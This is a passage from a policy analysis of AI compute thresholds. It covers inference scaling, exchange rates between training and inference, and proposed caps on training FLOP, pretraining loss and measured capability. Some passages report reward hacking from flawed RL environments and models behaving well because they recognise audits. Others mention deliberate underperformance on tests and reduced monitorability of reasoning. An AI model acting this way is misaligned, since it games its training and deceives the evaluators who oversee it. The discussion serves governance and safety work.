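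His conclusion became milder within the year. The essay described inference scaling as a threat to the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, while Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) presents it as a complication. Models trained with a lot of compute can also think for longer, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. This is a good argument for thresholds meant to identify the leading models. It is weaker support for a treaty meant to keep every model below a fixed level of capability, because a permitted model can pass that level without overtaking the leading models.

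### The exchange rate between training and inference

Estimates of this trade-off predate reasoning models. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI studied several techniques, including search, repeated sampling and chains of reasoning. They concluded that a developer could typically cut training compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. For AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions, a tenfold cut took about 30 times as much inference. Where answers were easy to check, they thought a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this, but named hacking and chip design as possibilities.

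To test the trade-off on recent models, Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300.

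He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude of training saved, but his token counts give about 1.2. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives a factor of 14.4, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. He may have written a factor of 14 as 1.4 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it means that replacing training with more thinking takes less extra inference than he suggests.

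It is also less precise than either number implies. Each of his training-compute groups covers half an order of magnitude, so models in the two groups could differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 32. Depending on the true difference, the same token counts would give between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute.

His figure also needs correcting because it counts tokens, not FLOP. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so writing 14.4 times as many tokens takes less than 14.4 times as much compute. How much less depends on how the developer reduced the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, which scales model size and data together, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters.

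| Active parameters of the smaller model | Inference compute per task, relative to the larger model | In orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 14.4 times | 1.2 |
| 1.4 times fewer, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models | 10 times | 1.0 |
| 3.2 times fewer, as the Chinchilla rule implies | 4.6 times | 0.7 |
| 10 times fewer, with the same training data | 1.4 times | 0.2 |

These figures leave out the compute used to relate tokens to earlier text, which would raise them all somewhat. Even so, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule might train with a tenth of the compute by using about five times as much on each task.

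This exchange rate supports Ord's example surprisingly well. If it held for three steps, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷, which is fewer than Ord assumed. But it may not hold for that long. Ruiloba Portilla plotted the combinations of training and inference compute that gave the same score, and they form a rough L shape. Near the corner, a developer can replace some of one kind of compute with the other, but along either arm, even a large increase in one replaces almost none of the other. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the useful span is often a few orders of magnitude, so three steps could be near its end or beyond it.

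His data show diminishing returns to extra tokens in every half-year period he examined. Scores at a given number of tokens rose over time, and on some tests the best score came with more tokens than before. But the rate at which extra tokens improved scores had no consistent trend.

Ruiloba Portilla considers the shortage of data his main limitation, because few results remained in each group once he had divided them by training compute, tokens and date. Most of the training-compute figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and tasks with checkable answers. He also compares different models instead of giving one model more time to think. The models that write the most have probably had more reinforcement learning, so some of the gain he attributes to thinking may come from training.

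He did not study repeated sampling with a checker, the form of inference scaling that Villalobos and Atkinson thought could replace the most training. The plateaus he found therefore provide little evidence about the tasks where Ord's argument is strongest.

### Where more thinking stops helping

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison, because the company released them together and presumably trained them in similar ways. The larger one took nine times as much training compute but has only 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget.

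The value of extra thinking varied by test, and the larger model generally gained more from it on harder tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service with tools, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons use only two settings for each model, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios mean little.

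Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder and longer tasks, although he concludes in one passage that it works best on them. If the larger model gains more from thinking on hard problems, the smaller one falls further behind on them as both think for longer.

A controlled experiment helps explain why. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave simple problems of adjustable size to five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In one task, the models had to add up a list of n whole numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. Leaving out a small allowance for the success rate that remains on very long lists, it was about

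e^(−n/ν)

where ν measures the model's capability. It was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. Larger models did not write noticeably shorter solutions.

Combining these figures with the formula for repeated attempts shows that a smaller model can match a larger one with little extra compute on problems just beyond its reach, but needs far more on problems a few times larger. For a list of 100 numbers, the smallest model succeeds about 2.3% of the time and the largest 76%. With a perfect checker, the small model needs 62 attempts to match the large one. Because it has 47 times fewer parameters, this takes only about a third more compute. For a list of 300 numbers, the large model still succeeds 44% of the time, but the small one would need about 50,000 attempts and 1,000 times as much compute to match it.

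Adding numbers is an artificial task that a model could do with a calculator, but *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit across 19 models on standard tests. Accuracy on easier mathematics levelled off with less than 10¹⁶ FLOP of inference. Accuracy on harder tests kept improving with much more compute, but no additional amount was enough once a problem was too complex for the model.

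### Measurements with very large budgets

AISI has run leading models with far more tokens than most evaluations allow. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with five attempts at each task under each condition. The table shows the average gain when they raised the token budget from its usual level to the largest they tried. The last column, calculated from their figures, puts the gains on a common scale.

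| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
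| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench mostly reflects a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench is a real exception, since using 625 times as many tokens produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

Splitting the same budget among ten attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, when a single correct attempt counted as success. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget helped much less, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

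The effect is larger on long hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports it as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack that takes an expert around 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

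On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. For a model the size of V4-Pro, processing a billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the extra compute for long contexts. That is only a hundred-thousandth of its pretraining compute.

Some of these tokens do not really substitute for training. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, points out that a bigger job needs more tokens just as it takes a person more hours. AISI's measurements fit this. An agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. An agent that fails at 2.5 million tokens may have been working well when the evaluators stopped it. The jump from 2 hours to 14 therefore shows that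 the smaller budget hid much of the models' ability, but not that a weaker model could have caught up by thinking longer.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. Across the past year's releases, the best time horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, while their token savings were less consistent. Giving every model a larger budget therefore tends to widen the gap between generations. This counts against the idea that thinking makes training unimportant, although the newer models may owe much of their advantage to reinforcement learning and better methods rather than more training compute.

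Large budgets have done less for open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which the research organization METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement would cost about $2,500 in human work. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that human researchers became better value than the agents once the budget passed a threshold, which was $3,300 or lower depending on the model.

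A developer prevented by compute limits from training a larger model might instead run existing models to search for better training methods. In METR's figures, the returns from doing so levelled off early. That result may already be out of date, since METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that models must work out by trial and error, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

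### Capability added outside the model

Longer thinking is one of several ways to improve an AI system without changing its base model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements non-model gains. Inference gain comes from more compute at run time. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from something the developer did not have, such as classified data or a government's expertise in weapons.

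Examples of inference gains involve both small and large differences in compute. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, repeatedly combined several of its own solutions into better ones and so performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 3, which is generally the stronger model, and so beat it on several prominent tests.

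Systems gain can matter just as much for dangerous abilities. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a hacking campaign. Designing a good scaffold takes expertise, but once people know how it works, anyone can copy it without training a model.

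Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still determines what these additions can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. They accept that the most capable systems will still need the best models, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve. Training limits are therefore better at holding back the most advanced systems than at preventing a particular ability from becoming widely available.

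*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, argues that a model's capability now depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the EU's threshold. This match does not show that longer thinking made up for less training, because R1 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

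Caparelli Piochi also argues that safety tests go out of date when developers run them at one inference budget and then deploy the model with a larger one. AISI's results strongly support this. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so an evaluator with a lower limit would have missed those abilities. *The Inference Gap* adds that outsiders often cannot inspect a model's reasoning to see what it could do, and that even visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

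Testing a model with a larger budget at release does not fully solve the problem, because inference gets cheaper and other people invent better scaffolds for the same weights. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and that they retest released models when better techniques appear.

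## What a limit tied to capability would have to measure

A limit tied to capability would have to specify which tasks matter and how much inference compute a model may use on them, because the same weights can perform like models with very different amounts of training. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest run that MIRI's draft treaty would permit. Epoch AI's researchers put the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training at about ten on some tests. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 10,000 times as much inference is worth another 2.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 630. Multiplying everything together gives

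10²⁴ × 10 × 630 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That total is about 60 times the American thresholds, but it is too high because the tenfold gain already includes the benefit of longer answers, which Epoch's researchers thought accounted for about half of it. Half of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2, so removing the overlap brings the total down to 2 × 10²⁷. Ord's rule may also fail well before inference has grown 10,000-fold. If extra inference stops helping after a hundredfold increase, it contributes a factor of 25 and the total falls to about 8 × 10²⁵, just under the American thresholds.

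The answer also depends on the task. On AISI's test of medical conversations, using 625 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement, so the model would perform about as well as expected from its training compute. The higher totals are more plausible for problems where a program can check each attempt. The same model could therefore fall above or below a limit of 10²⁵, depending on the task. Each limit that researchers and companies have proposed addresses part of this problem.

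### Limits on training compute

The simplest measure is total compute across all training, as in the EU. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), rollouts and synthetic data, so a developer can't reduce its total by moving compute to another stage and relabelling it. But it counts every FLOP equally. Suppose a developer with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 7% of it for RL, about the highest plausible share for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. By the 2020 scaling law, moving that 7% from pretraining raises the pretraining loss by only 0.4%, while the RL could improve scores on reasoning tests as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

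A fixed limit on total training compute also rewards research into more efficient training, since developers can use the compute they save to improve the model. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. Frontier training compute also doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing some efficient frontier models.

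MIRI's draft treaty adds a separate cap on post-training, at 10²³ FLOP. This would stop RL on the scale that xAI and Cursor now use. It might not have stopped R1-Zero, whose RL took between 2 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the earlier estimates. The s1 fine-tuning run nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition using at most 1/4,000 of the compute the cap allows. A cap low enough to prevent such a run would also prohibit most routine fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to read X-rays.

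If pretraining and post-training have separate caps, the boundary between them also matters. A developer who has used up the post-training allowance could put worked solutions from a reasoning model into the pretraining data. One who has used up the pretraining allowance could, as Kaplan points out, add ordinary next-token prediction to the RL stage. A regulator could avoid some of this by defining the stages by what the model learns from, regardless of their order, but synthetic reasoning text fits either definition. The post-training cap would also have to cover all the post-training a model ever receives, or a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP one after another.

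In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord suggests keeping the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. A regulator could apply this rule before anyone uses the model, because it requires judging whether the model can use inference well without measuring how much it uses. But Ord thought it would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

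When he wrote this in early 2025, reasoning models were a small and recognizable group. Now nearly every leading model is one, so the lower threshold would apply to most of the industry. That may be fine for a law that requires tests, though many more models would have to be tested. The distinction between reasoning models and others would matter mainly to developers trying to avoid the lower threshold. They could release a model without reasoning training and leave others to add it, which took a thousand examples or fewer in the s1 and LIMO experiments. To prevent this, the regulator would have to assess what a model could do after a little further training, and at that point might as well apply the lower threshold to everyone.

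### Adding inference to the total

A regulator could instead try to measure inference directly. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of logarithms, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights for how much each contributes to capability. With base-ten logarithms, C_OOM is measured in orders of magnitude. If a is 1, b is 0.7 and C_inf is measured as a multiple of normal use, the formula becomes Ord's rule of thumb.

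*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes a legal rule based on a similar idea. The rule would count only inference compute above the compute-optimal amount, which is what a developer would use to reach a given performance with the least total compute. The regulator would convert this excess into the training compute it replaces and add that to the model's total. The paper treats three extra orders of magnitude of inference as worth about two of training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ if someone ran it with 1,000 times the optimal amount of inference compute.

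The result is very sensitive to b. The studies Ord draws on support values from 0.5 to 1. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a limit of 10²⁶, the permitted increase in inference is 10^(2/b):

| Value of b | Permitted increase in inference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | about 720 times |
| 1 | 100 times |

No single value of b suits every use, because b is close to zero for medical conversations and much higher for problems with checkable answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* acknowledges that its rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where five or six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace three or four of training compute. If the regulator picks a high value to deal with hacking, it will restrict much harmless use that gains little from the extra compute.

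Ord's more basic objection is that compute thresholds work by identifying dangerous models, but a threshold that includes inference depends on how somebody uses the model. A company could publish the weights of a model that was well below the limit, and someone else could put it over the limit by running it for a week. The rule would also reward people for splitting a large job among several accounts or finding a scaffold that needs fewer tokens.

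Whether anyone could measure C_inf in practice is partly an engineering question. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI at the point of use: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcement. Fifteen received the highest readiness rating, meaning at least one major provider already sells a product containing the underlying technology. Ansari then considered 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles (the model's developer, the company running it, its user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold). The table shows some of the results. The last column leaves out adversaries to whom a mechanism does not apply.

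| Mechanism | Readiness | Adversaries it handles adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | Deployable now | 3 of 6 |
| Counting hidden reasoning tokens separately | Deployable now | 3 of 8 |
| Identifying customers and tracing their requests | Deployable now | 2 of 6 |
| Limiting how fast each customer can use a model | Deployable now | 2 of 6 |
| Reporting the results of capability tests | Deployable now | 4 of 9 |
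| Running models in sealed hardware that certifies what it ran | Two to three years | 2 of 9 |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output | Five to ten years | 0 of 3 |
| Measuring the energy each request uses | Speculative | 0 of 6 |

Commercial providers already count tokens because they bill for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report reasoning tokens to customers, so a regulator could ask them for inference totals without much new technology. Collecting those totals would raise privacy problems, since a record of every request reveals much more about individuals than a record of training runs. Providers also produce the counts themselves, and a government that ran its own models could misreport them. Ansari found no mechanism adequate when a company or agency with the resources of a state runs the model. Ansari's ratings also apply only to models that commercial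 providers host, so they are little help with an open-weight model that someone runs on their own chips.

These are Ansari's own judgements. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. But the broad pattern is probably right. Measuring inference is feasible under a law that regulates cooperative companies and much harder under a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

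### A cap on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would measure a result of training instead of the compute used. It would therefore account for improvements in pretraining recipes and data, which all compute totals miss. A developer who makes such improvements gets a lower loss, and so moves closer to the limit, even if the FLOP stay the same.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal for such a cap. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once the industry reached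 a milestone, a further limit would follow.

Pachocki expected transformative new capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text reached about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's most recent losses as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If the loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the unreleased model and 0.68 about a month and a half later. A limit meant to precede these capabilities would have to be in place by early 2027.

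Another advantage of loss is that it keeps falling as models improve, whereas many tests stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. A developer can also measure it before RL begins, when the model has not yet learned to pursue scores. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra called loss a natural quantity to limit.

The relation between loss and ability at a particular task is less convenient. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common way to forecast it, with an S-shaped curve:

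accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L))) + d

L is the model's loss and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy rises fastest. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to each task. For an invented task with a = 1, b = 100, L₀ = 0.75 and d = 0, a model with a loss of 0.80 succeeds 0.7% of the time, one at 0.75 succeeds half the time, and one at 0.70 succeeds 99% of the time. Each task has its own L₀, and nobody knows it for abilities that no model has yet shown. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Choosing a limit would therefore be largely guesswork, though stopping at the current level would avoid having to guess what lies beyond it.

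Companies would also need a common way to calculate loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 1,170 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

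Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, so another company's loss on it would partly reflect how closely that company's training data resembled OpenAI's code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. Under a cap, though, a company would benefit from doing badly on that set, so if it knew what the text looked like, it could leave similar text out of its training data rather than add it.

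#### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's reply lists gaming as one of three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A developer can raise the loss without making the finished model any less useful. For instance, developers normally shrink each change to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which brings a final improvement in loss. They could alter this schedule and make up for it during RL. They could also train the model partly on another objective, such as diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. Kaplan stresses that developers would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers pay for what a model can do, not for its loss.

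Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but a single token containing a Z in the test would make its loss infinite, because the model gives that token probability zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

Subtler versions can also work. Suppose a model gives some rare symbol a probability of one in a million whenever it appears, and the symbol makes up one token in a thousand. Each occurrence adds −ln(10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.014. The average loss of Anthropic's strongest internal model in November was only 0.012 lower than that of its best released model, Fable 5.2, so a defect that hardly any user would notice could hide an improvement of that size.

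Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to see whether its loss falls quickly. That further training would probably reveal the symbol trick. Changes with a legitimate purpose are harder to assess. A company may have sound technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and an auditor could not easily tell how much lower the loss would have been otherwise. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it.

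#### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a loss cap misses what happens after pretraining. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out, such a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Loss and capability are also unevenly related in Anthropic's newest models. According to figures listed by 机器之心, the loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet Anthropic's capability index rose by almost the same amount each time, 4.7 and 4.8 points.

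Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of the idea, and his proposal leaves room for other measurements. Kaplan's more serious objection is that a cap on loss alone would make AI development more dangerous, because companies would take a smaller base model and apply much heavier RL to it. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one is flawed, heavy training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, and the model can carry the habit of chasing scores into other situations. 凤凰网科技 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

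In support, Kaplan released results from automated audits of four models that went through the same round of post-training. The audits score how often a model misbehaves, and lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that models with stronger pretraining learn good behaviour more readily. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved well for the auditors. The audits also compare models whose pretraining differs in strength, while the objection is about adding much more RL to a fixed base model. Testing that would require several versions of one model with different amounts of RL.

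OpenAI worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan agrees and cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than earlier models did. But he says the monitoring models would improve too, and he considers it riskier to cap only pretraining while RL continues freely.

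It is uncertain how much extra RL a cap would cause, because companies already do a great deal. If a company that uses half its training compute for RL moved the other half to RL too, its RL compute would double. On the ScaleRL curve with B = 1, a run that had already used ten times the midpoint compute would go from 91% to 95% of its possible gain, which is a small improvement. But the company's researchers would also change their work, and better RL methods can raise the curve's ceiling. Kaplan's objection is more convincing about the researchers' redirected effort than about the freed chips.

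#### Why the AI Futures Project supports the cap anyway

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then probably build more capable ones without breaking the cap.

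Larsen and colleagues also expect an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while the cap is in force. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining algorithms even if they could not use them at full scale. When the cap ended, or if a company broke it or somebody stole the research, capability could rise very quickly to near where it would have been without the cap. Lorica mentions a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies would use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to combine the cap with limits on research into pretraining algorithms.

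They still favour the cap as it stands. Progress from post-training alone would be slower than progress from improving pretraining as well, and they think the time gained is worth having unless faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay does good. They consider a rule that leaves out RL incomplete, but think companies could add RL later, and that agreeing on a first standard would make this easier. They would want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki did not specify.

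Kaplan and the AI Futures Project agree on most of the facts, including that RL can continue under the cap. They disagree about whether an incomplete cap is a step towards a complete one or does harm in the meantime. If companies agreed in advance on a date for adding limits on RL, they would have less reason to reorganize their research around RL, and Kaplan's objection would be much weaker. If companies never agreed on any cap except the one on loss, he would probably be right.

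Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, rejects limits on models altogether. He argues that algorithmic progress will accumulate under any rule that only restricts which models a company may train, and that nobody knows how to show that it is safe to resume. He would rather limit the compute companies use for AI research, or make them wait before deploying new models.

### Limits on measured capability

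Testing the finished model is the most direct approach, since the result reflects everything that went into the model. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, reports that Epoch's capability index began rising faster at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. A regulator watching the index would therefore have noticed the change without knowing how the companies had achieved it.

Kaplan prefers a capability index to loss partly because the index is harder to game. A company that wants a low score must either make its product worse, which loses customers, or lie about it, which an auditor is more likely to detect. This argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, because the company has no customers to lose there and could give the auditor a weaker version or a smaller token budget. The model might also deliberately do badly if it recognized the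 test, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

Test conditions affect scores even when no one cheats. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic ran its own models in the best configuration it had and OpenAI's only in the configuration available to the public. If the legal limit were 178, this difference in setup might determine which company had broken the law. A limit on capability would therefore have to specify the token budget, tools and scaffold, or require a serious attempt to find the best ones.

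The index is also an average over many subjects. A cap on it would favor specialized models, which could be excellent at hacking or AI research but stay under the cap by scoring poorly elsewhere. To avoid this, regulators could set separate limits for particular abilities. Ansari describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to classify models under the EU's AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains. With separate limits, someone has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous, and each of those abilities needs a test.

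MIRI used FLOP because a capability test can only be run once the model exists, which is too late. This is less of a problem for RL than for pretraining. RL changes a model gradually, so a developer could test it at intervals and stop when it approached the limit. Pretraining can produce a base model whose later abilities nobody has yet tried to bring out, so loss is useful there as an early warning. Under Kaplan's proposal, companies would track loss before RL and capability afterwards. They would also test whether models can evade monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He adds an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to allow time for testing.

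The next table applies the candidates to four improvements from earlier sections and shows whether each would change the quantity that the regulator measures.

| Limit | Chinchilla's better recipe | R1-Zero's RL | s1's fine-tuning | 10,000 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One total for all training | No | By 7% at most | Hardly | No |
| Separate cap on post-training | No | Yes | Hardly | No |
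| Ord's lower threshold for reasoning models | No | Yes, by changing the model's category | Yes, likewise | No, but covers the model in advance |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | No | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Cap on pretraining loss | Yes | No | No | No |
| Measured capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the test allows as much |

### Why a filter can be less accurate than a prohibition

Plain compute thresholds do poorly in this comparison, but Heim and Koessler's case for using them as a first filter holds up against much of the criticism, because a regulator can still apply one with little effort before training begins. Ansari likewise calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that cannot be a whole regulatory system.

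A compute threshold used as a filter can tolerate mistakes because they can be corrected later. If it flags a harmless model, the developer does some paperwork and testing, and the regulator takes no further action. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with the right powers can still act, as the European Commission can by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistakes are harder to correct when the threshold is a prohibition. Nobody builds a harmless model above it, so nobody learns that the model would have been harmless. A dangerous model below it is legal, and its developer may have no duty to show it to anyone.

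Developers also have much more to gain from getting around a prohibition than from getting around a filter. A large company that redesigns a model to avoid a filter saves the cost of some tests and reports, which is small compared with the cost of a worse model. Redesigning it to avoid a prohibition may decide whether the company can sell a competitive product. If few companies try to evade today's thresholds, that would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty.

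A prohibition also needs a safety margin large enough to cover everything the measure leaves out. Suppose a treaty is meant to prevent anyone from reaching the capability of an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. In the more cautious version of the opening example, reasoning training and extra inference together had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 80. The limit would then have to be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the one in MIRI's draft. With the naive factor of 6,300, it would have to be 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/200 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated, a run that size would cost around $11,000, so the treaty would have to govern university departments and hobbyists.

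The margin would also have to allow for methods nobody has invented yet. A regulator using a filter can lower the threshold when a better method appears and test the existing models again. Under a prohibition, a better method would make the models already below the limit more capable all at once, and no one could withdraw those whose weights were public.

A filter has to cover most of the models it is meant for, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that misses most of a leading company's models for a year fails even as a filter. Lowering it to 10²⁵ FLOP would help for now. A second trigger based on test results would also help, by covering a model that reached the frontier with unusually little compute. The regulator could set both triggers low, since the only consequence would be closer examination.

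## Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary inference in a data centre

A limit on post-training only works if someone can detect post-training. Large-scale pretraining is fairly conspicuous, since thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to spot because the chips spend much of their time generating answers to training problems, which is the same computation as answering a customer. The difference is that RL uses the answers for training, so the model's weights keep changing. Inspectors could look for this in several ways, but none is ready for use between governments that distrust each other.

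### What an inspector can see

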